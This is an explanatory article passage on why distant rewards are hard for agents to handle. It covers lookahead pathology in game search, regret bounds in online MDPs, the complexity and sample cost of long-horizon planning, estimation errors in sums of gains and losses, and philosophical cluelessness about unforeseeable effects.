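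| Moves searched | P-games, 2 options per move | P-games, 5 options | N-games, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% correct | 63.7% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 61.2% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 60.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In P-games with five options, the program did worse with each extra move it searched ahead, until the search came within one move of the end of the game, where its estimates no longer caused it to choose bad moves. Deeper search always helped in N-games and mostly helped in P-games with two options.

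Minimax can give almost all moves the same score. Suppose half the positions at the search limit get the top score, independently of one another, and each player has five options per turn. A position where the program moves gets the top score if any of the five options has it, and the probability of this is 97%. A position where the opponent moves gets it only if all five have it, and the probability of that is 85%. After another turn each, 99.97% of positions have the top score, so the program is choosing almost at random. With two options per turn, the figure is only 65%. Nau proved that, under certain conditions on the estimates, a large enough number of options always leads to ties like these as the search deepens.

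The effect also depends on the number of possible scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports it with few distinct scores but not in its model with real-valued ones. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues traced it to three factors: how many options each position has, how similar neighbouring positions are, and how finely the estimates distinguish them. Chess has many options per move, but neighbouring positions are usually similar and some lines of play end early, which probably explains why deeper search helps there.

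The effect also occurs outside games with an opponent. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) studied it in programs that search for a route, and got promising results from changing the search depth as the program ran. The effect is separate from the extra computation that a deeper search requires.

### Rewards that nobody can forecast

Sometimes the agent has no basis for forecasting rewards. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) let rewards vary arbitrarily between 0 and 1 from period to period. The agent knows how its actions move it between states, and after each period it learns the reward each action would have given in every state.

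No agent can guarantee a high total reward here, since all the rewards might be zero. Even-Dar and colleagues instead measure the regret of an agent that doesn't discount. Regret is the average reward of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, minus the agent's own average.

In the method of Even-Dar and colleagues, the agent keeps a separate set of weights on the actions in each state. It doesn't score every policy, because with 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ of them. After each period, the agent raises the weights of actions that would have done well, counting both their immediate reward and their effect on later states. It calculates that effect as if the latest rewards and the current policy were to continue. The weights change slowly, so the agent has time to benefit from each policy before it moves on to another.

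The regret after T periods is at most

4τ²√(log A / T) + √(3τ log A / T) + 4τ/T,

where A is the number of actions and τ, the mixing time, measures how long the process takes to forget its starting state. The number of states doesn't appear. With two actions and τ = 5, the limit is about 0.9 after 10,000 periods, which is almost no guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1. It falls to about 0.09 after a million periods and 0.009 after 100 million.

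The guarantee depends on Even-Dar and colleagues' assumption that the effect of the starting state fades under every policy. This excludes cases where an agent must choose permanently between two doors, only one of which will ever give a reward. Without a forecast, the agent can do no better than choose at random, and half the time it will be stuck with the wrong door.

An agent can also have low regret and still get much less reward than it could have. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 only on even dates and the other gives a reward of 1 only on odd dates. A fixed policy that ignores the date averages 1/2 per period, so an agent that averages 1/2 has no regret, although it could have averaged 1. If the state recorded whether the date was odd or even, the best fixed policy would average 1, and the same agent would have a regret of 1/2 per period.

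Zhao, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Regret Of Online Markov Decision Processes*, compare the agent with sequences of changing policies, which is a stricter standard. No agent can match every such sequence. If a coin toss in each period decides which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, the best sequence in hindsight gets 1 every period, while any agent averages 1/2. A useful guarantee must therefore depend on how much the sequence changes.

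Regret can still shrink to zero when the agent sees only the reward it receives. For one such method, though, the known limit on regret shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of T rather than the square root, so cutting the limit tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many periods instead of 100 times. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, 2019) gives a limit that grows only with the square root of the mixing time but also grows with the number of states.

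The rewards must also not react to the agent. *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, by Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, makes this a condition of its guarantee that the average loss relative to any fixed policy tends to zero. If a farmer's sales push down the price of grain, the prices that occurred don't show what another policy would have earned.

The problem is harder still if the effects of actions change too. The guarantees in *Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) depend heavily on how much the transition probabilities can vary. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) removed that dependence, but its method is efficient only if the agent's performance is compared with that of a fairly small set of policies.

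## Why do distant rewards become too hard to compute?

An agent that knows how far ahead it must look may still be unable to calculate which option is best. There may be too many possible futures to search, and for some kinds of problem no method is fast in every case. The agent may also have too little data, or its forecasts may contain errors larger than the difference in reward between its options.

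### Searching through possible futures

An agent with ten actions and a horizon of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to choose from. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years.

Dynamic programming avoids most of this work. If two sequences lead to the same state with the same number of steps left, the agent has the same options from then on, so it needs to work out the best one only once. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, give the rule that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The highest expected reward from state s with n steps left is

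vₙ(s) = the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of vₙ₋₁ at the next state],

where v₀ is zero everywhere. The agent calculates v₁ for every state, uses it to calculate v₂, and so on. With 100 states and ten actions, each step takes at most 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 multiplications, so 20 steps take 2 million. Doubling the horizon doubles this work, but it squares the number of sequences.

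The method is fast only if there are few states. A factory with 20 machines, each in one of ten conditions, has 10²⁰ states, so the agent could not even list them.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent with a simulator doesn't need the list. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The agent tries each action C times from its current state, then C times from every state it reaches, and so on to a depth of H steps. It then works back to the present. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes the estimated value of an action with d steps left as

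Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V_(d−1) over the C sampled next states,

where V_(d−1) is the value of the best action in each of those states. The samples may give a poor picture of how likely each next state is, but the agent needs only their average value. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one, for the same reason.

The running time therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows as (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions. With two actions and three samples, the tree has 7,776 branches at a depth of five, 60 million at ten and about 4 × 10¹⁵ at 20. Guaranteeing near-optimal choices takes many more than three samples. For two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and a running time of about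 10⁸⁷², which is far too long to run.

The agent can reduce the computation by taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. The agent can also merge branches that reach the same state after the same number of steps. If only a few states are reachable, the merged tree grows in proportion to the horizon, as with dynamic programming.

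Kearns and colleagues proved that for any method that relies only on a simulator, there are problems where the computation grows exponentially with the distance to the reward. Imagine a path that forks in two at every step, with a single reward of 1 at a randomly chosen end. Nothing along the way shows which fork to take, so the agent must try a large share of the ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward 21 steps away is still worth more than 0.1 today, and a path that forks 21 times has about 2 million ends. With γ = 0.99, a reward 229 steps away is still worth more than 0.1, and the path has about 10⁶⁹ ends.

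### Sharing the sampled futures

Most problems are less extreme, because different actions often lead to similar states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes a planner that uses this overlap. The planner draws one shared set of possible states for each future step and evaluates every action on that set. If an action makes a sampled state twice as likely as the planner's sampling did, that state counts double in the action's average.

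This table gives the approximate number of items each method must process when there are ten actions:

| Steps ahead | Action sequences | Dynamic programming, 100 states | Sparse sampling, 5 samples per action | Shared sets of 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1 million | 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 2 million | 10³⁴ | 200 million |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 million | 10⁶⁸ | 400 million |

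The sparse tree is larger than the list of action sequences because the agent plans a separate response to each chance outcome. The last column is calculated for sets of a fixed size, but the sets must grow with the horizon to keep the error small. For a finite list of actions, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's guarantee requires a number of simulator calls that grows roughly with the fifth power of the horizon and a number of calculations that grows roughly with the ninth. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the calculations by about 512, which is a large increase but far smaller than squaring them.

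The guarantee holds only if no action makes any state vastly more likely than the common sampling does. The forking path breaks this condition. After t steps there are 2^t possible places, and each sequence of actions leads with certainty to a different one. Whatever sampling distribution the planner uses, at least one place has a probability of 2^(−t) or less, so the actions that lead there make it at least 2^t times as likely as the sampling does.

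In one test, the new planner steered a simulated object in a rotating frame, guided by a simple controller that became less reliable as the rotation increased. The planner's results stayed fairly steady, while two tree-based planners came close at high rotation only with their longest planning times. In a simulated lunar landing, the tree planners did best with little planning time, and their average results fell as they got more. These comparisons partly reflect differences in software, since the new planner's design suits graphics processors and the tree planners ran on different code. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman also acknowledge that their planner can waste most of its computation if it samples the wrong states or actions.

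### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified several versions of the MDP in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), and later researchers classified the cases they had left open.

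| What the agent observes | Horizon | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | Short, or endless | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough, but using many processors at once probably can't speed it up much |
| The current state | Finite, written in binary | EXPTIME-complete | Some cases take exponential time |
| Nothing | Short | NP-complete | A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one |
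| Part of the state | Short | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the time is probably exponential |
| Part of the state | Endless | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case |

"Short" here means that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description. The second row comes from Balaji and colleagues, who asked whether a given first action is best for a given horizon. As with the changing discount factors that Gan and colleagues studied, a short description can specify a very distant horizon, and dynamic programming would have to go through every step. Balaji and colleagues proved that no method can always avoid exponential work, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems rests on widely believed but unproven assumptions.

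An endless discounted problem can be easier to solve than a very long finite one. A discount factor written with 40 binary digits can also give an effective horizon of a trillion steps, and dynamic programming may again need exponentially many rounds. But an endless problem always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, and linear programming can find one in polynomial time. It can also find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time. With a finite horizon, the best action in a state can keep changing as the end approaches, and Balaji and colleagues conclude that there is probably no compact way to describe and evaluate an optimal policy in general.

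When the agent sees only part of the state, it has to base its actions on everything it has observed. A doctor who sees one of ten possible test results at each of 20 visits could see 10²⁰ different histories, and a full policy must say what to do after each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that even with unlimited preparation, an agent probably could not follow the best policy efficiently. Even if the agent is limited to policies with a short description, there is no known fast method for finding the best one. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE.

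In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy achieves a target value in an endless problem with partial observations. The result holds with or without discounting, but their results about approximate answers cover only undiscounted rewards. With discounting, an approximate answer is always possible in principle. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, everything after 66 periods changes the total by at most 0.01, so the agent can solve the 66-period problem and know the best achievable value to within 0.01. It still cannot always tell whether that value reaches the target when the two are extremely close.

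All these results describe the hardest cases, and a particular problem with a long horizon may be easy. For example, if a machine's best action never changes, finding it doesn't require a trillion separate calculations.

### How much data a long horizon needs

An agent that has no exact model or simulator and must learn from experience also needs more data as the horizon grows. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the data needed by some learning methods that don't build a model grows roughly with the cube of the effective horizon.

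| γ | Effective horizon | Cost relative to γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Much of this growth comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy for larger totals. If rewards are at most 1, an error of 1 is 10% of the largest possible total at γ = 0.9 but 1% at γ = 0.99. Statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so allowing an error ten times as large cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. Keeping the same percentage accuracy at γ = 0.99 would then take about ten times as much data as at γ = 0.9, instead of 1,000 times.

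The horizon's length can matter even less if the total reward is limited. Suppose an agent tests a policy by running it repeatedly, with a total reward between 0 and 1 for each run. About 740 runs are enough to estimate the average total to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether a run lasts ten steps or 10,000. If each of 100 steps could give a reward of up to 1, the same absolute accuracy could take 10,000 times as many runs.

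Finding the best policy is harder than testing one. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of runs needed to find it must grow with some power of the horizon, even when the total reward is at most 1. Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade disproved this in 2020 for problems with finitely many states and actions. In their method, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, though each run is still 100 times as long.

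Wang and colleagues assumed that no reward is negative, so a small total meant that each reward was small too. When gains and losses alternate, large rewards can add up to a small total. An agent that learns separately about each period of the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) must estimate the gain of 62 and the loss of 40 accurately enough to detect a total of −3.

### Small errors in large gains and losses

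At γ = 0.7, the stream's present value is 4 − 20.3 + 30.38 − 13.72 = 0.36. If the agent underestimates the third term by 2%, its estimate of the total falls by 0.61 to −0.25, and it refuses a stream it should accept. An error of 1.2% would be enough to cause this. If all four terms were gains, they would add up to 68.4, and errors of 2% in every term would change the total by at most 2%.

Suppose the errors in the four terms are independent and follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation as a percentage of each term. The agent's chance of making the wrong choice is then:

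| Standard deviation of the error in each term | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 10% | 46% |

Errors of 10% would be good for most forecasts of distant events, but they leave the agent choosing little better than chance. It loses only 0.36 by choosing wrongly here. But with errors that large, it could also calculate +0.36 for a stream that is really worth −4, and lose 4 by accepting it.

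Errors do less harm if the same mistake affects every term. An agent that overestimates all four terms by 10% still gets the sign of the sum right, since it has only multiplied the sum by 1.1. For the same reason, forecasting the difference between two options is often better than forecasting each option and subtracting. If both options depend on next year's electricity price, a mistake about the price may largely cancel.

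### A patient agent with noisy forecasts

Forecasts of the distant future are usually less accurate, so a sensible agent should rely on them less. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that this can make an agent with no time preference behave like a hyperbolic discounter.

In their model, the agent starts with a prior belief about what rewards of a certain kind are usually worth. This belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σᵤ². The agent then imagines a particular reward, t periods away, and gets an estimate s. The estimate is right on average but contains random noise with variance σ²t, so the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The best guess is an average of μ and s in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

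best guess = (μ/σᵤ² + s/(σ²t)) / (1/σᵤ² + 1/(σ²t)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by σᵤ²σ²t gives

best guess = (σ²t × μ + σᵤ² × s) / (σᵤ² + σ²t) = μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/σᵤ².

If the prior mean μ is zero, the best guess is s/(1 + αt). Since s equals the true reward on average, the average guess is the true reward multiplied by the hyperbolic weight. With α = 1, the average guesses for the four-period stream add up to +1/6, the same value the hyperbolic discounter gave it. A perfectly patient agent would therefore tend to accept the stream, although it would refuse if it knew the true rewards, because they add up to −3.

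The same argument gives exponential discounting only if the noise grows exponentially. With γ = 0.9, its variance must be about twice the prior variance after ten periods and about 38,000 times the prior variance after 100. Gabaix and Laibson consider such rapid growth unrealistic.

If the prior mean isn't zero, the comparison with discounting breaks down. Estimates shrink towards the prior mean, which can change their sign. Gabaix and Laibson give an example with μ = 1 and α = 0.1:

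| True reward | Average guess at a delay of 0 | 10 periods | 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Beyond ten periods, the agent on average mistakes a loss of 1 for a gain. A positive discount weight could not cause this, because a loss multiplied by a positive number is still a loss. The reward of 0.5 also seems to the agent to grow with distance. An agent that expects most of its projects to turn out well will tend to overlook the distant losses of a bad project.

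The agent's guesses are still the best it can make. They are right on average over all rewards of the same kind, and look biased only to an observer who knows the true value. In another example, a driver sees a distant pothole. Swerving would lose the driver 2 units of reward, and hitting the pothole would lose 4. But most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, so drivers on average expect to lose only 1.3 by hitting it, and they drive on. Better headlights would help them more than being told to care about the future, which would not help at all.

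Such an agent can also reverse its choices. Suppose α = 1, μ = 0, and the agent can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 one period later. When the 10 is five periods away, the agent's guesses average 1.67 for the 10 and 2.14 for the 15, so it tends to prefer the 15. When the 10 is available immediately, its guess for the 15 averages only 7.5, so it tends to take the 10. Unlike a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, the agent would not pay to commit itself in advance, because it expects to know more later.

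Several findings fit this account. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when a task with the same timing resembled foraging. In another experiment, people who had an extra hour to think about how to spread work over time had a discount rate 16 percentage points lower. The account also predicts that people think harder about large sums and so discount them less, which matches the magnitude effect.

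None of this shows that noisy forecasts cause most human discounting, and Gabaix and Laibson expect them to operate alongside true time preference. When an experimenter offers someone exactly $100 in a year, the person knows the amount, so any noise would have to be in their forecast of how useful the money will be. Some people in experiments also choose to restrict their later options, although few will pay much to do so.

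The model also implies that if forecasters have already moved their estimates towards the average to allow for uncertainty, raising the discount rate for the same uncertainty would count it twice.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

When effects are so distant that an agent has no useful forecast of them, it can rely only on its prior mean. If that mean is zero, the agent can ignore the effects, though philosophers disagree about whether it should.

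In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman criticised the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Many actions affect who is born, and so which descendants those people have. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen this, and our own actions may have effects as large. If the foreseeable effects are only a tiny part of the total, Lenman argued, we have almost no idea which actions have the best consequences.

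The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation. Suppose helping a stranger brings a foreseeable gain of 1, while the unforeseeable effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only 50.04%, but the expected gain from helping is still 1. Lenman doubted that we can assume good and bad effects are equally likely just because we can't foresee them. He also thought a foreseeable gain so small compared with the unknown effects would be a very weak reason to act.

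Hilary Greaves accepted part of the reply in *Cluelessness* (2016). In cases like helping a stranger across the road, for any story in which helping leads to a distant disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The unknown effects then give no reason to prefer either action, so even a small foreseeable gain can decide between them. This seems right for an agent that maximises expected value, because any difference in expected value is enough to settle its choice.

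Greaves thought other cases were harder. Giving money to prevent malaria saves lives, but it may also change the size of the future population. There are reasons to think this would make the distant future better and reasons to think it would make it worse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. The reasons aren't symmetrical, so the agent can't assume that they cancel. If reasonable estimates of the distant effects range from −2 to +2, a foreseeable gain of 1 leaves a total between −1 and +3. The agent could follow a rule of acting only when every reasonable estimate favours the same choice, as people who agree on a range of discount rates could, but here the estimates favour different choices.

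Discounting would make the problem smaller. With γ = 0.99 per year, an effect 500 years away counts for less than 1% of its size, so the foreseeable gain would probably determine the agent's choice. But an agent that adopted this discount factor only to escape the problem would also give almost no weight to distant effects that it could foresee, such as leaks from a waste dump that it knows will last 500 years.
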